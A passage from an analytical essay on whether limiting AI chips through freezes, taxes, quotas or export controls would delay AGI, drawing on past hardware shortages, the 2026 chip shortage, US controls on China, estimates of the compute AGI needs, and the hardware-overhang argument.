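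The starting dates have also moved since those runs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding and places the Automated Coder at a speed-up of about twentyfold. It estimates that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every 3.6 to 5 months. Growth at that rate from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 would put the Automated Coder in the first half of 2027, or later if the reported gain is too high. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, whose title puts the intelligence explosion in 2027.

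If those dates are right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would have about the same effect as the 2029 freeze in the earlier run, delaying the Automated Coder by about a year or less rather than nine years. Limits on chipmaking equipment take a year or two to affect the supply of chips, so they would come too late to delay it. They could still slow the later step to superintelligence.

Governments could also reduce research compute without reducing the number of chips. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) describes an option that would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 percent for making AI more capable, and the paper assumes that the safety research contributes as much as another 5 percent would, for an effective total of 10 percent. For a company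 that had been using half its compute to improve its models, this would be a fivefold cut. If total compute did not grow, progress would be about 3.5 times slower by the same power law.

Most of the delay would come while AI systems were still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project considers this a drawback because it expects the greatest risks later. Another of its options would bar companies from using an AI system in research until nine months after its training ended. That rule would slow progress less at first and more once AI systems did most of the research. It would have the largest effect if an intelligence explosion were fast, and very little effect if AI research continued to depend mainly on people.

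## What have chip shortages and export controls shown?

No government has yet limited the world's AI compute, so nobody has tested these forecasts directly. But chips and other computer parts have become scarce for other reasons, and those episodes give some idea of what a deliberate limit would do. Accidents have stopped factories, AI companies' demand caused a shortage in 2026, and American export controls have kept China from buying chips that other countries could still buy.

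### The 1993 fire and the 2011 floods

On 4 July 1993, an explosion and fire stopped production at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan that made most of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips. According to press reports collected in *Slowing Moore's Law*, the average price of memory on the spot market, where buyers get chips without long-term contracts, rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte within four weeks. Large computer makers bought most of their memory under contract, but the average price they paid on the spot market rose from $37 in May to $55.

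Part of this was panic, as speculators rushed to buy memory when they heard about the explosion, although the industry found plenty of substitutes for the resin within a week. The shortage lasted until the end of 1995, longer than any before it. Gwern points to a plateau in memory prices from about 1993 to 1997 as a sign that the fire had a lasting effect. But Jim Handy, a memory analyst quoted in the same essay, says that a shortage was already developing before the fire and that other causes kept it going. The fire probably explains the jump in prices better than the plateau that followed.

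The 2011 floods in Thailand caused a longer physical interruption. They hit a region with about a quarter of the world's capacity to make hard drives. Shipments did not recover until September 2012, and prices took longer. Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in bulk, paid 4 cents a gigabyte just before the floods and as much as 6 cents during the shortage, and did not pay 4 cents again until September 2013. By then, prices were two years behind any steady decline.

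Gwern had expected prices to catch up. Researchers at the drive companies presumably kept working during the shortage, so once the factories reopened, their improvements might have reached the market all at once. After a year without any sign of this, he made four forecasts that assumed no catch-up. They assumed only that prices would go back to halving every year, which he took to be the old rate, but they still proved too optimistic.

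| Date | Forecast, gigabytes per dollar | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 |
| August 2013 | 40.0 | 23.3 |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30.0 |
| August 2014 | 79.0 | 33.0 |

Between the first and last dates, the storage that a dollar bought grew by about a third a year instead of doubling, as Gwern had assumed it would. His rate was probably too fast even for the years before the floods. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by 45 percent between January 2009 and January 2011, or about 26 percent a year. From January 2015 to January 2017 it fell by 14 percent a year, so by that measure the rate of improvement roughly halved.

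The floods may not have caused that slowdown. The hard-drive industry had shrunk from scores of manufacturers to three, and the two largest, Seagate and Western Digital, were absorbing big acquisitions. With fewer competitors, they had less reason to cut prices. Customers were also moving from desktop computers to tablets. Either change could have slowed the decline in prices without a flood, and because both changes and the floods happened within a few years, their effects can't be separated using price data. The two-year setback is easier to attribute to the floods, since prices jumped as soon as the factories closed.

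Prices can also stop falling while the technology keeps improving. Manufacturers later released 6- and 8-terabyte drives, but for years these cost more per gigabyte than 4-terabyte drives. AI laboratories buy so many chips that a better chip at a worse price per FLOP would be of limited use to them.

### The shortage of 2026

The recent shortage is more relevant because it affects AI chips themselves. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that chip production is now the tightest limit on how fast companies can add AI compute. In 2024 and 2025 the usual limit was electricity.

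Manufacturers' caution contributed to the shortage. They had built too much capacity after the pandemic and lost money on it, so TSMC and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Demand then grew faster than they had expected, and new factories take years to build. TSMC used about 70 percent of its capacity for 3-nanometre chips in early 2025 and close to all of it by the end of the year. It reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Analysts lowered their estimate of Google's chip production in 2026 from four million to three million.

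Renting chips became difficult too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 for a year rose by 38 percent in five months, although most people in the industry had expected it to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. When the research firm tried to find clusters of only 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. New Blackwell systems had waiting times of several months, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

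Rents kept rising after that, according to figures from the data company Ornn reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Memory became even more expensive, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*.

| Item | Period | Change in price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year rental | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 an hour (+38%) | SemiAnalysis |
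| H100 rental | January to October 2026 | +35% | Asianet Newsable |
| B200 (Blackwell) rental | January to October 2026 | +120% | Asianet Newsable |
| H200 rental | January to October 2026 | +160% | Asianet Newsable |
| 16-gigabit DDR5 memory chip | October 2025 to September 2026 | $8.70 to $48 (+452%) | TechRadar |

SemiAnalysis arranges rentals, and the Ornn figures come through Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, so both firms have an interest in a strong market. Still, the two separate data sets show the same trend.

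Higher prices did little to increase the supply of memory. TechRadar reports that revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, was 369 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the quantity shipped grew by about 4 percent. It is unclear whether the 4 percent is growth over a quarter or a year, but either way, nearly all the extra revenue came from higher prices.

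This matters for the earlier calculations, in which growth in compute came mainly from growth in spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the largest cloud companies will increase their capital spending by 98 percent in 2026 and by another 50 percent in 2027. It also forecasts that memory and flash storage will take 47 percent of the total in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. If total capital spending in 2025 is set at 100, spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall from 105 in 2026 to 95 in 2027.

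Chip designers can use less memory. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering stacks of 8 memory layers instead of 12 for its planned Rubin Ultra chip. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply would be enough for 50 percent more chips. A quota on one component would encourage the same kind of redesign.

### Whether the shortage slowed AI

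AI models kept improving at about the usual rate. On Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That gain of about 16 points a year is slightly above Epoch AI's measured trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

The supply of AI compute never stopped growing, so the shortages and export controls don't show that compute hardly matters. CNAS puts the growth in production at more than threefold a year. Companies couldn't buy as many chips as they wanted, but they had far more than the year before. A binding quota would have left them with little or no growth.

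Other industries also absorbed much of the shortage. AI companies had been expanding by outbidding phone and computer makers for capacity at the same factories, and shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 percent in 2026, according to TechRadar. Under a worldwide limit on AI chips, laboratories could only outbid one another. Even without a limit, the capacity that AI companies can take from other industries is running out, since AI already accounts for most of the demand for DRAM.

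Laboratories also had some protection from the shortage because they often rent large clusters for four or five years. The price of a new one-year contract therefore affects smaller companies first. Memory buyers also have long-term contracts, and price caps in these contracts cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026).

When laboratories ran short of compute, they could limit or delay services to customers before cutting research. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy times of day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that a lack of compute had kept the company from offering some new features and models. Shortages also affected research to some extent. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's most intense internal discussions were about how to divide compute between teams.

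Even a real slowdown might not show up in the index. Suppose the shortage cut the growth of laboratories' compute from fivefold to threefold a year, and compute contributes half of all progress. Progress would then be about 16 percent slower, a loss of about 2.5 points over the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index ended that period about two points above its trend, so a loss of that size would be within its ordinary fluctuation. The effect would also come late, because developers train a model months before they release it, on chips they ordered even earlier.

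The main difficulty is that AI progress helped to cause the shortage. Better models attracted more customers, and the companies serving them bid up the price of chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first months of 2026. When demand drives up the price, we would expect a year of high prices to also be a year of rapid progress. A tax would raise prices without changing how useful AI is, so buyers might respond differently.

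For the same reason, the shortage can't tell us the elasticity of demand to use in the earlier tax calculations, though it does suggest that the elasticity is low for the keenest buyers. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return 5 to 10 times what they cost, so rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. That estimate relies heavily on the firm's own experience with the tools. If the estimate is right, even a tax that doubled the price of chips would delay the leading laboratories by less than the six months calculated earlier for an elasticity of −1.

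### Export controls on China

The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later to close loopholes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *more products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued broader limits in the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May without enforcing it.

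The United States then loosened its policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, and the January 2026 rule described earlier, published in the Federal Register, set the conditions. One condition limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to American customers, so the limit stops rising once American customers switch to newer chips.

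By 11 May 2026, the government had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. These figures come from a congressional report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). An H200 has about the same peak computing speed as an H100, so the approved chips would have had nearly 60 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, and the requested chips more than twice its capacity.

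Far fewer chips seem to have come into use, partly because the Chinese government wants companies to buy Chinese processors and has its own restrictions. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and that several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October, then announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Any shortage of Nvidia chips in China in late 2026 is therefore partly due to Chinese government policy.

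Chinese companies have also used foreign chips that are not counted in the licence figures. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes reports of widespread smuggling, allegedly through grey markets in Malaysia and Singapore. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion. The rule against large-scale remote access took effect only in November 2026, so its results are not yet visible.

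American laboratories gained some of the chip supply that China lost. In March 2026, when uncertainty about the rules held up H200 sales to China, Nvidia shifted some of its production capacity at TSMC to its next generation of chips, which CNAS reports that OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered.

### Did the controls slow China or teach it to manage without?

Epoch AI estimated that from 2023 to 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months on its capability index, with a range of 4 to 14 months. No comparable measurement exists from before the export controls, which began only a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese laboratories might have lagged even without the controls, because they had less money or had started later.

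Both sides of the argument usually cite DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. Its R1 model surprised many people in January 2025 by coming close to leading American models after a fairly small training run. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 is based on, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to better memory management and synthetic data, and argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the chip shortage rather than being held back by it.

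But DeepSeek still relied on American hardware. It trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules and that the US government banned a year later. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had commercial and political reasons to complain about the ban, although he could also have played it down to reassure investors and customers.

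Zhipu, now called Z.ai, provides better evidence of substitution. Its GLM-5 model relied entirely on Chinese chips and had coding abilities similar to those of American tools, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). This shows that a laboratory can build a competitive model without Nvidia chips, though it is unknown how much better GLM-5 would have been with more or faster chips. The article also argues for looser controls on the grounds that scaling had hit a wall by February 2026, but Epoch AI's index has kept rising since then, which undercuts that claim.

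Both sides can be right, because a laboratory with fewer chips has more reason to save compute and may still end up behind. DeepSeek also published its methods and models, so American laboratories could use the same savings on much larger clusters. Such copying would keep them ahead even if the controls had made Chinese researchers more inventive.

If chips were limited worldwide, every laboratory would have the same reason to use them more efficiently, and some would probably find efficiencies that they now overlook. DeepSeek's record can't show how large those gains would be at the frontier, because the company was working towards abilities that American models already had.

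### What a lag can and cannot show

A follower can be very short of chips and still lag by only a few months. Suppose its compute is always *R* times smaller than the leader's, and both grow *g*-fold a year. Suppose also that the compute needed to match an existing model falls *c*-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

lag in years = ln *R* / (ln *g* + ln *c*)

With fivefold annual growth, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by about six months if *c* is 16 and five months if *c* is 60, the two figures from MIRI's study of catch-up progress. By the same formula, the seven-month gap would imply a compute handicap of about fivefold if *c* is 3, 13-fold if *c* is 16 and 28-fold if *c* is 60, so a small gap is compatible with a severe shortage of chips.

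The formula leaves out differences in talent, data and money, so it can't establish how large China's handicap is. It does show how much a follower gains from copying a leader. If every laboratory in the world lost nine tenths of its compute and then resumed fivefold annual growth, none could catch up by copying a better-equipped rival. The delay would be about 10 months if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, or up to the 17 months calculated earlier if they did not.

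A lasting worldwide limit on chips would differ even more from the export controls, because under those controls American laboratories kept adding chips and producing better models for others to copy. If the American laboratories also had to stop adding chips, the gap between the two countries might close altogether, and AGI might be delayed by years for both.

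## Could the chips that already exist be enough for AGI?

If today's chips can already train and run AGI, researchers lack only the right method, and a limit on making new chips could delay AGI only by slowing their search for it. If AGI needs far more compute than exists, the same limit would delay it until better algorithms reduced the compute it needs to what was available. Analysts can count the existing chips fairly well, but their estimates of the compute AGI needs differ by a factor of billions.

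### The chips in use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. The total has probably more than doubled since. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts recent growth at 2.6-fold a year.

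An H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second. If the 16 million ran at a third of that speed, they would perform about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP a second. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which these chips could repeat in 35 minutes.

Nobody controls all the existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. OpenAI had the most, at 1.7 million, and split its compute that year about evenly between research and serving customers.

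Peak speed also understates how many AI systems the chips can run. Li found that capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in the same year, because newer chips also move and store data better. That figure measures theoretical capacity. Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half its calculated capacity in a test with the model Kimi K3, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Still, a quota written in FLOP per second would miss part of this growth.

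### Estimates from the brain

In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would match the human brain at its tasks, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods multiplies three numbers. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between its cells. Each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and about once a second, and imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. The product is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not enough, given the right software, and put the chance that the brain's work needs more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10 percent. (Emulating a particular brain could take much more.)

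A single H100 exceeds 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. If artificial brains each need 10<sup>15</sup>, the chips running at the end of 2025 could support about 10 million of them, or 100,000 if each needs 10<sup>17</sup>. So once someone has trained an AGI that is about as efficient as a brain, there are plenty of chips to run it on. Similarly, Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best current models, which are less capable than AGI.

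Training is the harder part. Open Philanthropy describes it as turning computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. A person of 32 has lived about a billion seconds, so a brain working at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would have performed about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by that age. GPT-4's training used about 20 times as much computation and did not produce AGI. Either the brain learns much more from each operation, or evolution had already provided much of what it would otherwise have to learn.

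Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague, tried to allow for this in her 2020 report *Biological Anchors*. She combined several estimates of the compute needed for training, ranging from the amount one brain performs in a lifetime to the amount all animal brains performed during evolution. She based other estimates on a neural network about as powerful as the brain, and varied the length of the tasks it would have to learn from. Longer tasks require more compute because the network has to run for longer before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

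Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would mean AGI required roughly 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods. She forecast AGI in the 2050s, which most forecasters now consider late. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She relied mostly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, and assumed somewhat slower progress than that. In a 2025 review based on Epoch AI's data, John Crox found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra had expected. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold.

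Nobody has built AGI, so none of this tests the 10<sup>35</sup> figure directly, but newer data rules out some of the possibilities that require less compute. AI systems can now do most tasks that take a person seconds but still aren't AGI, so training on very short tasks was evidently not enough. Astral Codex Ten argues that AGI probably doesn't need to learn from tasks lasting years either, because people can divide most projects into shorter pieces.

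### Estimates from current models

The AI Futures Project prefers to use benchmarks to estimate how much compute AGI would require. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* bases the estimate on METR's time horizons, which avoids guessing how the brain computes.

The slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured can turn a target horizon into FLOP. Going from 16-hour to month-long tasks takes 175 times as much effective compute, as calculated earlier, and going to 2,000 hours, or a year of work, takes about 42,000 times as much. Laboratories don't publish the compute behind their best models, so suppose the 16-hour model took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. (With fivefold annual growth, the largest runs would have gone from GPT-4's size to 10<sup>27</sup> in about two and a half years.)

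The table compares these results with the chips running at the end of 2025. For Cotra's estimate, it assumes six years of algorithmic progress since 2020, at either threefold or tenfold a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Training compute, FLOP | Time on all running chips |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, at the brain's efficiency | 10<sup>24</sup> | Under 2 minutes |
| Cotra, with algorithms improving 10-fold a year | 10<sup>29</sup> | 4 months |
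| Month-long tasks, current methods | 1.8 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 7 months |
| Year-long tasks, current methods | 4.2 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 130 years |
| Cotra, with algorithms improving 3-fold a year | 1.4 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 430 years |

Both of Cotra's rows start from the same 10<sup>35</sup>, so the disagreement about past algorithmic progress alone changes the answer from four months to four centuries. The rows for current models are at least as uncertain, because they extend a slope several orders of magnitude beyond the small and medium-sized models it was measured on, and because the ability to do month-long software tasks might fall well short of AGI.

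A single laboratory has much less computing power. If OpenAI had used its whole end-of-2025 fleet for one six-month run, it could have performed about 1.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a tenth of what the month-long tasks require. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the same run would be enough for month-long tasks in about two years and for year-long tasks in about seven. On these assumptions, the existing chips are not quite enough today but could be within a few years, even if nobody made any more.

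### Byrnes's case for a cheap undiscovered method

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks all the estimates for current models are irrelevant. He expects that large language models will never become AGI, and that a different kind of learning algorithm will get there with very little compute (Byrnes 2025, *Foom & Doom 1*).

Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The design has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which it evolved for. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He thinks developers compensate with enormous amounts of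 compute and engineering.

Compute and performance would also be related differently for a different algorithm, as they are for the Transformer and the LSTM, so trends measured on language models would not apply to it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what such an algorithm would need to run. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. All the chips running at the end of 2025 could together do that much computation in two seconds.

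In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. The two figures agree, since ten H100s at full speed perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in two weeks. MIRI's draft agreement would not require anyone to declare such a cluster, because its threshold is 16 H100s. A tax that doubled the price of ten H100s would add a few hundred thousand dollars to the project. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once they knew how, and that monitoring large data centres would help only slightly.

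On this view, AGI takes time because the idea behind it is hard to work out. Byrnes gives a rough range of 5 to 25 years. He says the important work is done on toy models by researchers who publish freely, and he doubts that governments could or should try to regulate it. Limits on large clusters might encourage this work by making methods that need less compute more attractive to researchers and investors. Byrnes says some researchers already present their alternatives to language models as safer.

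### Would the method really arrive cheap?

If such a powerful method exists, it is odd that nobody has found it, given how much it would be worth. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields. He answers that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, take a long time to find, and that the cortex proves there is something left to discover. The cortex does prove that an efficient algorithm exists, but not that people can find it with small experiments or that the first version they find will be as efficient as the brain.

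A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that before researchers have the complete method, they will have a worse version, perhaps one that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. Someone with a large cluster would get useful results from that version well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Researchers could also combine it with language models or train it to imitate people, which would bring results earlier and make progress more gradual. In Go, for example, the commenter estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much compute.

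This is a good argument against AGI appearing suddenly in a basement, but it gives less support for limiting new chips. A thousand human lifetimes of computation is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which a data centre with 1.5 million H100s could perform in about 12 days. As the comment notes, the big data centres built for language models would probably still be there. To stop the inefficient version of AGI from being built, governments would have to restrict how companies use existing chips, as well as how many new ones they buy.

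The search could need large experiments too. The Transformer's advantage was small in small models, and researchers with few chips might have missed it. Byrnes replies that a brain-like algorithm would not depend on data and compute as language models do, and that once researchers understood the brain in outline, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers would help them fill in the details. This is possible, but Byrnes himself says that the cortex simulations built so far have had no practical use, and there is no working example yet that anyone could test at different scales.

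History gives some support to the view that new methods take off only once the hardware for them exists. Neural networks were decades old when AlexNet, trained on two gaming graphics cards, won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) makes a similar point about the boom that followed ChatGPT. Manufacturers were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for games, and factories could easily switch to designs for AI. Vast amounts of digital text were also available for training, so the idea could spread as soon as it worked.

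That history counts against Byrnes if scarce hardware held the earlier ideas back. It also suggests a weakness in chip limits, because nobody had made those gaming chips for AI. If someone discovered a new method today, far more hardware would already be available to run it, including hundreds of millions of ordinary graphics cards that a limit on AI chips might not cover.

So far, the best systems have come from scaling and refining language models. When Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's method, he predicted a shift that would make her calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten observes that no such shift has happened yet. The record since 2020 therefore favours the estimates based on current models, although Byrnes would expect the same record until shortly before the new method appeared.

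### How better methods wear out a fixed limit

Even without a new paradigm, ordinary improvements would gradually weaken any fixed limit. Suppose a government caps the size of training runs, and that AGI would take 10,000 times the permitted compute with today's methods. If algorithmic efficiency grows *c*-fold a year, the gap closes after

years = ln 10,000 / ln *c*

The table uses three of the efficiency rates discussed earlier. The last column assumes that the limit slows algorithmic progress, so that each doubling takes twice as long.

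| Efficiency gain per year | Years until the limit no longer prevents AGI | If each doubling takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| 16-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 | 4.5 |

The factor of 10,000 and the slowdown in the last column are invented. The 16-fold and 60-fold rates are probably too high for this purpose, because they come from MIRI's study of catching up with known capabilities.

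The slowdown could be much worse than a factor of two if the cap also froze the compute for experiments. The earlier formula for fixed experiment compute, starting at threefold a year with *b* = 0.5, gives about 180 years instead of 8.4, though it leaves out AI labour. But if Byrnes is right, the gap could close in a single step, whatever the average rate had been before.

A government could try to maintain the gap by lowering the cap. With efficiency tripling every year, it would have to lower the cap by two thirds every year. Starting from the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in MIRI's draft, the cap would fall to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP after five years. An undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s could do that much computation in three days at half its peak speed.

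## Would AI progress catch up once the limits were lifted?

A government might repeal a limit on chips, let it expire or fail to enforce it. If laboratories could then quickly make up the missed progress, the limit would delay AGI by less time than the limit itself lasted. Catching up this fast could also be dangerous, because several years of progress might happen within months, leaving little time to test each new system before the next.

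### The argument from 2010

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a forecast by several AI researchers that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. These AI researchers based the forecast on their expectation that processors as powerful as the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades.

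In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, Sandberg doubts that software would follow hardware so reliably. Computer hardware had become a billion times more powerful since 1970, and 20 times as many people worked in computer science, yet AI had not improved to match. Progress might depend on rare insights that build on one another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

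Suppose first that hardware is the limit. Researchers know how to build AGI before they can afford a big enough computer, and they build it as soon as they can. The first AGI then uses nearly all their compute. They can't run many more copies, or much faster ones, until they get more hardware, so AI grows no faster afterwards than the supply of chips.

Now suppose software is the limit. Hardware becomes good enough for AGI, but nobody has the right method, and compute keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for it. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies of the AGI, or bigger and faster versions. Sandberg calls the surplus compute a hardware overhang. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call it a "computing overhang" and warn that the AI population could soon outnumber people.

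The argument implies that AGI would develop more gradually if it came early than if it came late. It also gives a reason to slow hardware progress even if doing so wouldn't delay AGI. Suppose a computer able to run one AGI becomes affordable, but the software takes another 20 years. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chips, the same money will by then buy enough computing power to run about 2,900 copies. If price-performance takes twice as long to double, it will buy enough for about 54. AGI arrives on the same date either way, but much less abruptly if hardware improves more slowly.

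Sandberg therefore mentions deliberately slowing Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in chips, as a possible precaution against a late breakthrough. He doubts that this would happen, because most people would not expect the breakthrough and would have little reason to maintain expensive protections against it.

With current methods, the hardware-limited case would be less gradual than it looked in 2010, because the chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that they could run hundreds of thousands.

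### What would be left over

People now use "overhang" in several ways. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that the most common definition among friends its author asked was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author objects that whether there is enough hardware depends entirely on the algorithms, since good enough ones would need very little. The author suggests asking instead how far developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs.

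For limits on chips, it helps to keep three things apart:

- Chips that factories have made but that the rules bar from AI development. Laboratories could switch to using them as soon as the rules ended.
- Chips that factories would have made without the limit. Nobody has these in storage, so someone would still have to make them.
- Algorithms that researchers have found but that nobody has run at scale.

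The table assumes that a limit lasts three years and that AI compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate given earlier for chip sales. A limit on use holds the compute for AI development at its present level while factories keep making chips as before. A limit on production lets factories replace old chips but not add to the total. The table shows the compute available for AI development, starting from 1.

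| | Just before the limit ends | Just after | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 16 | 16 | 39 | 98 |
| Limit on use | 1 | 16 | 39 | 98 |
| Limit on production, then 2.5-fold growth a year | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Limit on production, then fivefold growth a year | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Compute returns to its old path as soon as a limit on use is lifted. If the limit was on production, compute stays three years behind if growth resumes at the old rate. Catching up would take four years even if growth resumed at fivefold a year.

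Once the limits were lifted, compute might well grow faster than before for a while. If a quota had made manufacturers shut down production lines, they could restart them within months, and half-empty data centres might already have power and cooling. Designers might also have kept improving their chips. At the recent rate of improvement, chips would do 3.3 times as much per dollar after three years, so the first new chips would add more compute than the same spending did before the limit.

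Laboratories might also have saved the money they could not spend on chips. Those savings would help them catch up if chip factories were sitting idle. If the limit had stopped companies from building factories, the extra money would mostly raise chip prices until new factories opened, which takes two to five years.

A tax doesn't create a stock of chips that developers are barred from using, so AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) excludes policies that raise the cost of compute from the overhang argument. Repealing a tax would still speed up purchases. In the earlier example, a tax that doubled the price eventually left the stock of compute 50 percent below its untaxed level. If repeal returned purchases to normal and factories could meet the demand, the gap would shrink to 12.5 percent within a year, because new chips would soon far outnumber those that went unbought under the tax.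 A temporary tax would therefore cause little lasting delay, though it would have set the stock back by only six months of growth to begin with.

Unused algorithms are likely to accumulate only under some rules. If a government limited compute alone, laboratories would use most improvements in the training runs they were still allowed, and only methods that need very large runs would have to wait. Plan A would leave more algorithms unused, because an international consortium would ban companies from using any it considered too dangerous, as Forethought notes.

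### Do pauses only store up progress?

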